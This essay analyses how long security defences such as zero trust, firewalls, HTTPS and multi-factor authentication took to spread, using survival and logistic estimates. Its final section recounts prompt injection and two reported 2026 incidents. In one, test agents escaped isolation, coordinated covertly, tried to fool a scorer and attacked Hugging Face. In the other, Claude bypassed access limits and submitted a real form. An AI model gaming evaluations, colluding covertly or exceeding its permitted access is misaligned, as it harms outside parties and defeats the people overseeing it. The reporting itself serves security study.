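Zero trust checks people when they log in, as multi-factor authentication does, and also checks each request they make afterwards, even from inside the network. Security specialists have promoted the idea since 2004, and in 2021 the US government ordered its agencies to adopt it. Counting from 2010, the adoption lag is at least 14 years, and there is no agreed point at which an organization has finished adopting it.

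### The path of one request

NIST's guide *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares a traditional office network to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint and can then walk around the whole boarding area, where everyone is treated as trusted. A zero trust airport would have a checkpoint at every gate. Under zero trust, a request's location on the network is not a reason to trust it, so a laptop at headquarters gets the same checks as one in a café.

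Suppose an accountant working from home opens the payroll system.

1. The request reaches a gateway in front of the payroll system, which passes it to a separate program called the policy engine.
2. The accountant proves who they are, usually with multi-factor authentication.
3. Device management software reports on the laptop, including whether the company owns it and whether it has the latest security updates.
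4. The policy engine compares all this with the organization's rules. It can also consider the time, the location and any unusual behaviour. It then approves or refuses the request and logs the decision.
5. After an approval, another program tells the gateway to open a connection to the payroll system, with only the permissions the task requires.
6. The gateway monitors the connection and can close it if something changes. The organization keeps records of requests and traffic, and uses them to improve its rules.

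Access to payroll does not give the accountant access to other systems, such as the contracts database, which requires a separate decision. The same steps apply to requests from software. An intruder who takes over the accountant's account can still do anything the accountant is allowed to do, but will find it much harder to reach other systems.

The preparation is a bigger obstacle than the checks themselves. Rose and colleagues advise organizations to first identify everyone and everything that uses the network, then every device and system on it, and then the processes that depend on them. Many organizations have never made such lists, and without them they can't write sensible rules about who needs access to what.

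### From the Jericho Forum to BeyondCorp

In 2004, the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, pointed out the weakness of relying on one fixed barrier around a large network. Before the term "zero trust" existed, the Defense Department had published a similar design called "black core".

In January 2010, Google announced that intruders based in China had broken into its network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, which researchers named Operation Aurora, also hit at least 20 other large companies. The intruders got past the companies' firewalls.

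John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term "zero trust" at about the same time. *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025), a report by NASA's inspector general, dates the term to 2009. The title of Kindervag's best-known report on the idea, *No More Chewy Centers* (2010), recalls Cheswick's description of Bell Labs' network from twenty years earlier.

Google responded to Aurora by redesigning its network, and described the result in a series of papers from 2014 under the name BeyondCorp. Employees reached internal applications through a gateway on the open internet that checked both the person and the device. Being in a Google office gave them no extra access. Google had to build an inventory of its devices and move employees over in stages, after checking that their usual work would still function.

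Few organizations could have copied BeyondCorp, so it doesn't mark when zero trust became available, just as Bell Labs' homemade gateway doesn't mark when firewalls did. *The evolution of network security* (2024), an article published by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes "zero trust network access" as one component of a package of security services that Gartner defined in 2019. Ordinary organizations could therefore buy at least part of zero trust by 2019, and probably somewhat earlier.

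By then the old design also suited fewer organizations. Employees used applications on other companies' servers, and many worked outside the office. APNIC points out that sending all their traffic through a central firewall could slow it down. Some organizations therefore had practical as well as security reasons to change, which makes the slow progress since then more notable.

### The federal deadline of 2024

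The US government supplies the best evidence on how quickly organizations can adopt zero trust, because it set a deadline and auditors checked some of the results.

In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had hidden a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds network software that many businesses and federal agencies used. In May 2021, an executive order told agencies to plan a move to zero trust. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the order as the White House's response to the attack. *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set out the details, with goals for the end of fiscal 2024 (30 September 2024).

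The goals covered five areas: identity, devices, networks, applications and data. For example, agencies had to stop accepting text message codes and app prompts from staff and require phishing-resistant logins instead. They had to encrypt web traffic inside their networks. They also had to make at least one internal, login-protected system safe to use over the public internet, which would show that it no longer depended on the firewall.

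Even agencies that fully carried out OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* would have had much left to do. Young called the strategy "a starting point", and the document describes its aim as a shared baseline of "early zero trust maturity".

In a contractor's survey of 300 federal officials, 63% said their agency would meet the requirements on time or early (WashingtonExec, 2022). But only 52% were actively implementing a strategy, and 58% named the need to rebuild or replace old systems as one of their main challenges.

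The official results looked better than the forecast. Federal chief information officer Clare Martorana said in September 2024 that the 24 largest agencies were "all in the high 90 percent range", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Across all agencies, the completion rate had risen from 81% to 87%. She did not explain exactly what the percentages measured.

NASA is one of those 24 agencies. Its inspector general published a list of the 19 tasks OMB had set, with NASA's progress on each as of August 2024.

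| When NASA expected to finish | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Already done | 4 | Accepting reports of security flaws from outsiders |
| October to December 2024 | 5 | Encrypting all internal web traffic |
| Fiscal 2026 to 2028 | 3 | Ending rules that make staff change passwords regularly |
| Fiscal 2029 | 3 | Requiring phishing-resistant logins |
| No date set | 4 | Making one internal system safely usable over the internet |

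NASA had therefore completed 4 of the 19 tasks (21%) a month before the deadline. It had written another nine into its plan but had not yet carried them out. Counting those brings the total to 13 (68%), still well below Martorana's figure in the high 90s. Martorana must have used a more generous measure, or one that covered different things.

OMB wanted the password task done by January 2023, but NASA expected to finish it in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2028, more than five years late. Missing technology can't explain the delay, because the task mostly involves removing a rule. NASA OIG found that OMB's order came with no money, that NASA had no central inventory of its old systems, and that the office in charge often failed to consult the people who run missions.

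The list also overstates NASA's progress, since the work covered only its corporate systems, such as email. NASA had not started on its mission systems or on the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The office leading the work was responsible for just 51% of NASA's desktops, laptops and servers.

NASA may be slower than most agencies, because few others run equipment as old or as unusual. But *Cybersecurity* (2026), a wider audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), also found gaps when it examined the zero trust plans of 22 large civilian agencies. As of August 2026, almost two years after the deadline, five had addressed all the guidance that GAO selected. Agencies blamed limited staff and funding, among other things.

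The headline of Bracken (2026), *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, goes too far. GAO assessed agencies' plans, which may be better or worse than their actual defences. Bracken reports that 20 of the 22 agencies had a full plan of some kind. Only 13 had documented how far zero trust had progressed on all of their most important systems, while six had done so in part and three not at all.

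Several agencies also hadn't finished the first step in the NIST guide, which is to identify who and what uses their systems. GAO told the departments of Agriculture, Education and Energy, among others, to finish it. An agency without a complete list can't enforce zero trust everywhere, because it doesn't know whose requests to expect.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, OMB had made the 2022 goals its core measures of agencies' security. But three and a half months after the deadline, OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) listed improving the measures of zero trust among the work still to be done.

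### The Defense Department and 2027

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, published its own zero trust strategy in October 2022. As of December 2026, it has about ten months left before its deadline at the end of fiscal 2027.

The Defense Department's early progress was mainly in writing plans. GovCIO Media & Research, a trade publication, reported that the department's zero trust office had approved 39 plans from component organizations. The DoD inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) later checked 11 of 45 such plans and found that seven contained everything the law required. Some officials said they had to identify all their equipment before they could plan. The department also hadn't finished its zero trust policies for weapon systems or for the technology that runs physical equipment.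 GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that four of the 24 DoD business programs it reviewed had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline.

The deadline still stood in February 2026 (GovCIO Media & Research, 2026, *War Department Advances Zero Trust to Meet 2027 Deadline*). Nine months later, the department was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a shared identity system, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) called the "critical first layer" of its zero trust design (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Defence staff already log in with smart cards, so DISA isn't starting from nothing, but even a finished prototype would be far from a system that the whole department uses. In the same month, DISA's head said the department couldn't move fast enough without a standard design (Harper,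 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*).

These are signs that the department will miss the deadline for at least some of its systems, but they don't measure how much protection is in place. On 3 December, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) covered a breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. The breach doesn't measure protection either, because intruders can get into a well-defended system and one incident can't show how well the rest of the department is protected.

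### Why there is no clear majority date

Zero trust is a set of practices that organizations adopt by degrees, whereas a firewall or a website certificate is either in place or not. Rose and colleagues call it "a set of guiding principles", accept that an organization may not carry out every principle in full, and expect most to run a mixture of zero trust and traditional defences.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA publishes a model that grades organizations separately in the five areas that OMB used. Such a model makes progress easier to track, but someone still has to decide which grade counts as adoption, and in how many areas. Suppose 60% of organizations reach a certain grade in each area, and that doing well in one area has no connection with doing well in another. The share that reach it in at least one area is

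1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

and the share that reach it in all five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

In reality, organizations that are good in one area tend to be good in others, so the gap would be smaller. It could still easily determine whether adoption is above or below half.

The grades can change too. CISA first published its model in 2021 and added a new stage near the bottom in 2023. An organization that had done a little could then claim to have left the traditional stage without changing anything on its network. Standards can also rise as attackers improve, and the experts Bernstein consulted after the Air Force breach described zero trust as a moving target. Martorana similarly said that zero trust "is not a destination".

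Marketing adds to the confusion. A company may buy a product labelled "zero trust" that checks remote workers' access to a few applications, and then report in a survey that it has adopted zero trust. NASA OIG quotes a warning from Forrester, the firm where the term began, that trying to buy zero trust as a product "sets organizations up for failure". When a company that sells these products pays for a survey, it also benefits from a high adoption figure, which persuades buyers that they are falling behind.

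Gartner sells research and advice rather than security products, so its figure of 63% for full or partial adoption is somewhat better evidence. But the 303 security leaders it surveyed in late 2023 worked for organizations that had already adopted zero trust or planned to. If the 63% is a share of that group, the figure for all organizations must be lower.

### Has a majority adopted it?

The 63% figure supports the view that most organizations have adopted zero trust. Components of zero trust are also common. Most workers at Okta's customers use a second factor, for example, and Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that many organizations already had parts of a zero trust design in place.

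Requiring complete coverage may also be unreasonable. NASA still communicates with Voyager 1, which launched in 1977 and is now more than 15 billion miles away, and its inspector general thinks modern security techniques are probably too risky for that mission. If every system had to comply, NASA might never count as an adopter. Zero trust probably reached a majority of large organizations by late 2023 under a rule as generous as DSIT's for two-factor authentication, which requires only one protected application.

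The main argument against calling zero trust widely adopted is that, according to Gartner, it covered half or less of a typical adopter's environment. If that was true of most of the 63% of organizations that had adopted it, then fewer than 32% of all organizations had covered more than half of their systems. The phishing-resistant logins that OMB included in its zero trust strategy were rarer still, even among workers at Okta's customers.

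Partial coverage is a bigger problem for zero trust than for two-factor authentication. A second factor on the payroll system protects payroll even if the company has no other defences. Zero trust is supposed to stop an intruder from moving around inside a network, but an intruder can still move freely through any part it doesn't cover. A fair test of adoption is therefore whether an organization enforces zero trust across most of its systems. By that test, most organizations had not adopted it by late 2023.

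### A minimum of 14 years

The best recognition date is 2010. The Jericho Forum had described the problem six years earlier, but in 2010 a major company responded publicly to such an intrusion, Aurora, and Forrester began advising others to do the same. Rose and colleagues also wrote in 2020 that federal agencies had been under pressure to move in this direction for more than a decade.

About 14 years passed between January 2010 and Gartner's survey in late 2023. Counting from the Jericho Forum gives about 19 or 20 years, and counting from 2019, when parts of zero trust were clearly on sale, gives only about four.

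The true lag is probably longer than 14 years. It would be nearly 17 if most organizations still fell short in December 2026, and the federal evidence suggests many did. But government agencies may be slower than companies, and GAO audited their plans rather than their networks. The longer estimate is therefore a reasonable guess, but only the 14-year estimate is supported by a survey.

Zero trust is best treated as an unfinished case, with a known minimum adoption time but no date for majority adoption. Guessing a date would make the evidence look more precise than it is. Leaving zero trust out would be worse, because excluding one of the slowest defences would bias the base rate towards faster adoption.

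## Turning the histories into a range of lags

Most large organizations had firewalls about seven years after the Morris worm, while HTTPS took about 23 years to reach most websites, and zero trust has no date for majority adoption. These lags can't be averaged because the one for zero trust is unknown. The table lists the dates established so far. It has two rows for multi-factor authentication because the lag depends on whose adoption is measured, and it adds DNSSEC as a well-documented defence that has not been widely adopted.

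| Defence and population | Recognized | Available | Half | Nine tenths | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, large organizations | 1988 | 1991 | 1996 | 2001 | 7 |
| HTTPS, top million sites | 1995 | 1995 | about 2018 | unknown | 23 |
| Multi-factor authentication, workers at Okta's customers | 2005 | 1980s | about 2021 | not by 2025 | 16 |
| Multi-factor authentication, all British businesses | 2005 | 1980s | not by late 2025 | no | at least 20 |
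| Zero trust, most of an organization's systems | January 2010 | by 2019 | not by late 2023 | no | almost 14 or more |
| DNSSEC, domains | 2005 or earlier | about 2006 | not by 2026 | no | at least 21 |

The lags are rounded to whole years, except for zero trust, where the evidence runs from January 2010 to late 2023, just under 14 years. The figures cover different populations (large organizations, websites and workers), and no source measured all the defences in the same way. Saturation dates are too patchy to use. Even for HTTPS, saturation varies by region. Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, in *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, used early 2025 data from 140 million Firefox users and found that HTTPS carried more than 95% of page loads in Europe and North America, but 85% in Asia and 81% in Africa.

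### The median lag, including unfinished cases

In 1958, the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for estimating typical durations when some cases have not ended yet. Doctors use it to estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. The method treats an unfinished case as having lasted at least as long as observed so far, without guessing when it will end.

The calculation goes through the lags from shortest to longest and tracks the share of defences that still lack a majority. Each time a defence reaches its majority date, the forecaster multiplies that share by

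1 − (defences reaching a majority at that lag ÷ defences still under observation)

An unfinished case counts as under observation until its known minimum, then drops out. With Okta's figure for multi-factor authentication, the four main cases give:

| Lag | Event | Under observation | Share still without a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Firewalls reach half | 4 | 100% × 3/4 = 75% |
| Almost 14 years | Evidence on zero trust ends | 3 | 75% |
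| 16 years | Multi-factor authentication reaches half | 2 | 75% × 1/2 = 37.5% |
| 23 years | HTTPS reaches half | 1 | 37.5% × 0 = 0% |

The share first falls to half or less at 16 years, so the median lag is 16 years.

Adding DNSSEC raises the median to 23 years. Firewalls are then one case in five, so the share of defences without majority adoption falls to 80% at seven years. At 16 years, one of the three defences still under observation reaches a majority, and the share falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. It stays there, just above half, until HTTPS reaches a majority at 23 years. Measuring multi-factor authentication among British businesses instead of Okta's workers also gives a median of 23 years, with or without DNSSEC, because it then becomes another unfinished case.

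One extra case can move the median by seven years because the median can only fall at one of the three lags at which a defence reached a majority. The final 0%, which implies that every defence reaches a majority within 23 years, is also an artefact. It arises because the case with the longest lag in the data is one that reached a majority.

The method assumes that a defence still short of majority adoption is as likely to reach it as the others that had gone equally long without it. This is doubtful for DNSSEC, whose adoption has stayed below 10% for two decades. If DNSSEC never reaches a majority, the median is still 23 years, but the share of defences without a majority after 23 years rises from zero to 27% (53% × 1/2). The median is therefore safer to use than the end of the curve.

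A much shorter typical lag is hard to reconcile with the four cases. If the true median were below seven years, all four would have taken longer than the median. The chance of that would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, if the cases were independent random draws from all security changes. They are not random draws, so this is only a rough guide.

### Other start dates

Most of the disagreement about the dates is over when practitioners recognized each threat. The next table shows the median for the four main cases, recomputed with one choice changed at a time. Where the share of cases that have not reached majority adoption stays at exactly half between two lags, any figure between those lags could be the median.

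| Change | Median lag in years |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Count HTTPS from Firesheep in 2010 | 8 to 16 |
| Count HTTPS from Snowden's disclosures in 2013 | 7 to 16 |
| Count multi-factor authentication from the 1979 password study | 23 |
| Count zero trust from the Jericho Forum in 2004 | 16 to 23 |
| Count every defence from its availability date | 23 |

Of the changes considered here, only the later dates for HTTPS shorten the median lag. Measuring every lag from a famous incident produces short lags because it leaves out the years when specialists knew about the threat but few others acted.

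Counting from availability usually starts the clock later, but it lengthens the median because of multi-factor authentication. Companies could buy code tokens in the 1980s, long before regulators declared passwords inadequate, but having a product on sale did little to speed adoption. Counted from then, the lag for multi-factor authentication grows to more than 30 years.

### Picking only the successes

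The four main defences are all well known, which could bias the result. To see how much this matters, the forecaster can add four less famous defences from the history of public key infrastructure: post-quantum encryption (10 years from the NSA's 2015 announcement to half of Cloudflare's browser traffic), RPKI (14 years), DNSSEC (unfinished after 21 years) and encrypted email (unfinished after 30 years).

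With all eight defences included, the share without a majority falls to 87.5% at seven years and 75% at 10. Zero trust then drops out of the estimate, just before RPKI reaches half, and the share falls to 60% at 14 years and 45% at 16. The median is still 16 years, because two of the added defences were fairly quick and two were very slow. But after 23 years, an estimated 22.5% still have no majority, compared with none of the original four. Choosing famous cases seems to hide the failures more than it shortens the typical lag.

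Leaving out the unfinished cases shortens the median lag. The five finished defences among the eight have a median of 14 years. In the five-case set with DNSSEC, dropping the two unfinished cases cuts the median from 23 years to 16. Kahneman would have made the same mistake if he had asked only about the textbook teams that finished.

The eight cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because five of the defences use public key cryptography and adoption was measured in different ways, from browser traffic to internet routes. Selection can also make lags look too long, since people forget defences that spread without trouble. One example is SSH, a secure way to give commands to a distant computer, which replaced older programs that sent passwords unencrypted. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, treat it as a success but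 give no dates from which to calculate a lag.

A reasonable range for the lag is seven to 23 years. The median is 16 years under the main choices and 23 under several others that are about as defensible. The range has no firm upper limit, because zero trust or a similar defence could take longer.

### The chance of beating the fastest case

A forecaster may also want to know how likely a new defence is to spread faster than any of the old ones. There is a simple rule for this. Put the new case in a group with the four past ones. If nothing distinguishes it from them beforehand, each of the five is equally likely to be the fastest, so the new one has a one in five chance. With n past cases, the chance is

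1 ÷ (n + 1)

Under this rule, a new defence has a one in five chance of reaching a majority in less than the seven years that firewalls took. Zero trust's missing date doesn't affect this estimate, because zero trust has already taken longer than firewalls did. Adding DNSSEC lowers the chance to one in six, and using all eight cases lowers it to one in nine.

The rule requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any lags, the forecaster would consider every assignment of the same lags to the defences equally likely. For example, seven years for firewalls and 23 for HTTPS would be as likely as 23 for firewalls and seven for HTTPS. The lags can differ widely and even influence one another, as long as knowing which defence is which doesn't help the forecaster predict which lags will be short.

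Exchangeability could fail in several ways. Security changes may be getting faster as more software updates itself, in which case a new defence has a better chance than one in five. The four main lags, in order of recognition date, are seven years, 23, 16 and almost 14 or more. They show no clear trend, but four numbers are too few to rule one out. The new defence may also differ in a way the forecaster can see from the start, such as needing a technical solution that nobody has found. Finally, if the past cases were chosen because they succeeded, a new one that wasn't chosen that way is more likely to stall.

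The rule works best as a starting probability, which keeps a forecaster from calling a record-breaking adoption impossible or expecting one without a reason.

### A long wait, then a fast climb

The lag to a majority hides how adoption grew along the way. New technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few people are left to convert. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

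share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the year when the share reaches half, and k sets how steeply it rises. Converting each share to log odds, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), makes the formula easier to use because the log odds rise by k every year.

Thompson and colleagues gave ranges for HTTPS in Chrome, from which 40% in 2015 and 95% in 2020 are reasonable picks. The log odds are −0.41 for 40% and 2.94 for 95%, so

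k = (2.94 + 0.41) ÷ 5 = 0.67 a year

Going from 10% to 90% raises the log odds by 4.39, which takes about 6.6 years at 0.67 per year. If the curve is extended backwards, HTTPS would have had 10% of page loads in 2012 and 1% around 2009, about 14 years after Netscape released its protocol. Other values from the same ranges give a rise from 10% to 90% in four to seven years and put the 1% point between 2008 and 2011.

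The curve fits only roughly. It reaches 50% in the summer of 2015, but Google (2016) did not announce until November 2016 that more than half of desktop page loads in Chrome used HTTPS. Threatpost reported that Firefox's two-week average passed 50% about two months later. Starting the curve from 30% in 2015 moves the crossing to early 2016, which is closer to the reported dates.

Data from before 2015 offer a better test of the backward projection. *The Cost of the "S" in HTTPS* (Naylor, Finamore and colleagues, 2014) studied the traffic of about 25,000 home customers of a large European internet provider. HTTPS made up 44% of their web connections in September 2014. APNIC's review of the paper, *The Cost of The "S" in HTTPS* (2014), gives about 18% for April 2012, when the series starts. The fitted curve is at 10% on that date. A curve through the provider's two readings is less steep and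 reaches 1% in about 2006. The two curves needn't agree, because one measures connections and the other page loads, but in both, HTTPS barely spread for at least a decade.

Counts of certificates and domain names from that decade are consistent with this. According to Ozment and Schechter, in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 certificates for web servers and 40 million registered .com names. Even if every certificate had belonged to a different .com name, less than 1% of those names would have had one. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption* likewise describes HTTPS as limited to a few sites, mostly shops, up to 2007, and dates the wider move from 2008.

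Other defences can go through the same calculation:

| Series | Readings used | k per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum encryption, requests to Cloudflare | 32% in 2025, 57% in 2026 | 1.04 | about 4 |
| HTTPS, page loads in Chrome | 40% in 2015, 95% in 2020 | 0.67 | about 7 |
| Firewalls, large organizations | 52% in 1996, 95% in 2001 | 0.57 | about 8 |
| Multi-factor authentication, Microsoft workplace accounts | 27% in September 2022, 38% in February 2024 | 0.37 | about 12 |
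| Multi-factor authentication, workers at Okta's customers | 33% in 2020, 66% in January 2024 | 0.34 | about 13 |

Each row is based on two readings, so the figures are rough. For firewalls, replacing the 2001 figure with the Computer Security Institute's 81% for 1998 gives a lag of about six years instead of eight.

Firewalls and HTTPS spread at similar speeds once they reached 10% adoption, but their lags differ by about 16 years, nearly all because HTTPS took longer to reach that point. On its fitted curve, the firewall reached 10% of large organizations in about 1992, three years after the worm and one year after the first complete product. HTTPS took about 17 years to reach 10% of page loads. Multi-factor authentication was also slow to start. Microsoft's figure for workplace use was still below 2% in 2019, 14 years after the regulators' guidance, but was above 25% soon after the pandemic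 began.

A two-point fit can be badly wrong if adoption has already levelled off by the second reading. Kerschbaumer and colleagues published a Firefox series on HTTPS use that starts below 30% in 2014 and ends above 80% in 2024. A logistic curve through those endpoints would take almost 20 years to go from 10% to 90%. But the share doubled between 2016 and 2019 and then flattened, so the curve averages a fast climb with a long plateau. The series also undercounts HTTPS because of how Firefox used to record page loads.

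The curve describes how adoption grew but doesn't explain why. No one could have used it in 2005 to predict that HTTPS would become widely used, because adoption looks flat both for a defence that is about to spread and for one that isn't.

### Why organizations wait

Part of the explanation is economic. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, notes that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't bear the losses. In its example of card fraud, American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who knew that complaints would go nowhere became careless.

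HTTPS had a similar problem, since the site owner paid for the certificate and the visitor bore the risk. Firewall owners, in contrast, protected their own machines, which probably helps explain why firewalls had such a short wait.

Ozment and Schechter studied a different obstacle, defences whose value depends on how many others have adopted them. In their model, an organization adopts when the benefit exceeds the cost, and the benefit grows with x, the share that has already adopted. One version of the benefit is

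B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), with Q = e^M − 1

where M is the benefit once everyone has adopted. If the cost is c, adoption pays for itself only above the tipping point

x = (e^c − 1) ÷ (e^M − 1)

Suppose M is 3, in arbitrary units. With a cost of 2, the tipping point is 33%, so nobody wants to adopt until a third already have. Halving the cost to 1 lowers the tipping point to 9%. A modest subsidy can therefore matter a great deal, and so can a rule that forces a small group to go first. The model also produces a wait followed by a climb, because adoption sustains itself above the tipping point but doesn't grow on its own below it, however valuable the defence would be if everyone had it.

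The problem is worse for defences that prove who sent something. If only some senders sign their messages, a recipient can't tell whether an unsigned message is a forgery or from an honest sender who doesn't sign. Accepting unsigned messages lets forgeries through, but rejecting them also blocks those honest senders. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) applies the same reasoning to email, where the records that help providers detect forged senders become more useful as more domains publish them.

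SSH avoided this trap because people mostly used it to reach their own organization's computers, so each organization got nearly the full benefit whatever others did. Anderson and Moore make the same point about IPsec, a way of encrypting internet traffic that companies adopted for private connections to their own networks. Companies also bought their first fax machines to link their own offices.

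This divides the histories fairly well at the extremes. Firewalls needed no one else's cooperation and spread fastest, while DNSSEC needs a great deal of it and has barely spread. But multi-factor authentication and zero trust also protect an organization that adopts them alone, and both have been slow. They burden every employee or require a complete list of systems, and the benefit is an intrusion that doesn't happen. Buyers also struggle to tell good security from bad. Anderson and Moore compare the software market to a used car market in which only the sellers know which cars are faulty. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't check, so good cars disappear from sale. Buyers have similar trouble checking a product labelled "zero trust".

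### Whether pushes cause the climb

A push is a step by a vendor, platform or government that makes a defence free, switched on by default, or compulsory. Pushes accompanied most of the rises in adoption, but some came too late to have started them. Browsers began warning about unencrypted pages after most desktop page loads were already encrypted. Okta required a second factor from its customers' administrators when 91% already used one. NIST's advice on firewalls came in late 1994, when adoption among large organizations was already well under way.

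The best evidence that deliberate efforts can increase adoption concerns defaults. When Microsoft made multi-factor authentication free, adoption rose by about one percentage point in a year. It rose far more after Microsoft turned the feature on by default for new customers, although the pandemic contributed. For HTTPS, Naylor and colleagues found a sharp jump in April 2013, when Facebook turned encryption on for all its users. The timing leaves little doubt that Facebook's change caused the jump, but the increase was in Facebook's own traffic, so it doesn't show that other sites followed.

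A few such decisions could change the total substantially. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) reports that in June 2016, HTTPS covered 47% of user actions in Chrome on Windows but only about 13% of domains. Google and Facebook alone accounted for around 65% of HTTPS traffic.

The effect of free certificates is harder to isolate. Helme, in *The encrypted web is coming*, notes that HTTPS in Firefox had been gaining about one percentage point every four months before Let's Encrypt opened, and about one a month afterwards. Growth normally speeds up in the middle of an S-shaped curve, but on the curve fitted to Chrome it would rise only from 14 to 17 points a year between a share of 30% and a share of 50%, far less than a fourfold increase. That supports Helme's view that free certificates made a real difference. But HTTPS connections at the European provider had gained about 11 points a year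 before Let's Encrypt existed, so adoption was already rising without it. Encryption had also come to need less computing power. Naylor and colleagues quote Gmail's engineers, who found that it used less than 1% of their servers' processing power.

Free certificates also spread HTTPS partly because hosts turned it on by default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attributed a sizeable part of that year's growth to large hosts such as WordPress.com and Shopify turning on HTTPS for all their sites (statement reposted in Price, 2016, *EFF*). Mirian and colleagues found the same pattern among less popular sites in 2017. HTTPS worked on 81% of those behind Cloudflare, which enabled it automatically for free, compared with 25% of those that ran their own servers and 24% of those at GoDaddy, which charged for it on most plans. Careful owners may have preferred Cloudflare,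 but the gap seems too large for that to be the whole explanation. The researchers calculated that moving all customers of the 20 largest hosts to HTTPS would have raised adoption among less popular sites from 40% to 69%.

Requiring a security change has only sometimes got it adopted. The card companies required online shops to use HTTPS, but for a decade its use didn't spread beyond shops and banks. Ozment and Schechter conclude that the rule never pushed HTTPS past its tipping point. That makes sense, because a shop's certificate gives a newspaper no reason to buy one. US agencies missed the White House's zero trust deadline, which came without funding and required each agency to rebuild its own network. Europe's payment rules did bring in second factors, after several extensions. Microsoft's requirement for consumer accounts took effect almost at once, because Microsoft could block a login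 until the user complied.

DNSSEC is a case where a security tool exists but few of the companies that could switch it on have done so. Domain owners usually rely on a DNS operator, a company that runs their part of the internet's directory. A newer standard lets these operators set up DNSSEC automatically. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) found that only three operators had implemented it, although 99.9% of the domains those three ran conformed to the standard.

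## How far safeguards for agents have come by December 2026

Most safeguards for AI agents already exist, but surveys suggest that only about a third to a half of organizations use any particular one. Security specialists recognized the threat in about 2023, so adoption has lagged by more than three years so far, without yet reaching a majority of organizations. No defence available today reliably stops prompt injection.

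### When practitioners recognized the threat

In September 2022, people found they could make programs built on the language model GPT-3 abandon their task by typing an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack prompt injection that month, by analogy with SQL injection. The attacker was usually the program's own user, so the attacks mostly produced embarrassing output.

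In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described a more serious version of prompt injection, the one that threatens agents. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or email, and the model reads them while working for someone else. Later that year OWASP, a nonprofit that lists common software weaknesses, put prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

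The best recognition date is therefore 2023, when people other than the discoverers responded in public. Counting from when the problem was named would add a year to the lag. Counting from 2026, when six government agencies issued joint guidance and AI companies reported serious incidents, would make the lag misleadingly short, as counting HTTPS adoption from Firesheep does. Recognition that agents can overstep without an attacker came later, in 2025 or 2026.

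Few organizations had AI agents in 2023. By early 2026, 64% had them in pilot or production, according to a survey of 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals covered in TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*. Many of these organizations have therefore faced the risks of agents for only a year or two.

### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two of them from the nonprofit evaluator METR, spend six days at its offices studying what had happened. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

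The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some tasks were impossible by accident, and the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they all installed software from the same store and could leave one another messages by creating folders in it. Over five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

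Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags. But in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

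These counts are approximate. The transcripts were so long that the investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Anthropic's model Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that the company also cut live web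 access for its internal evaluations.

Neither report measures how often agents misbehave at ordinary companies, because AI developers deliberately push their models in tests. But METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

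### Isolated execution

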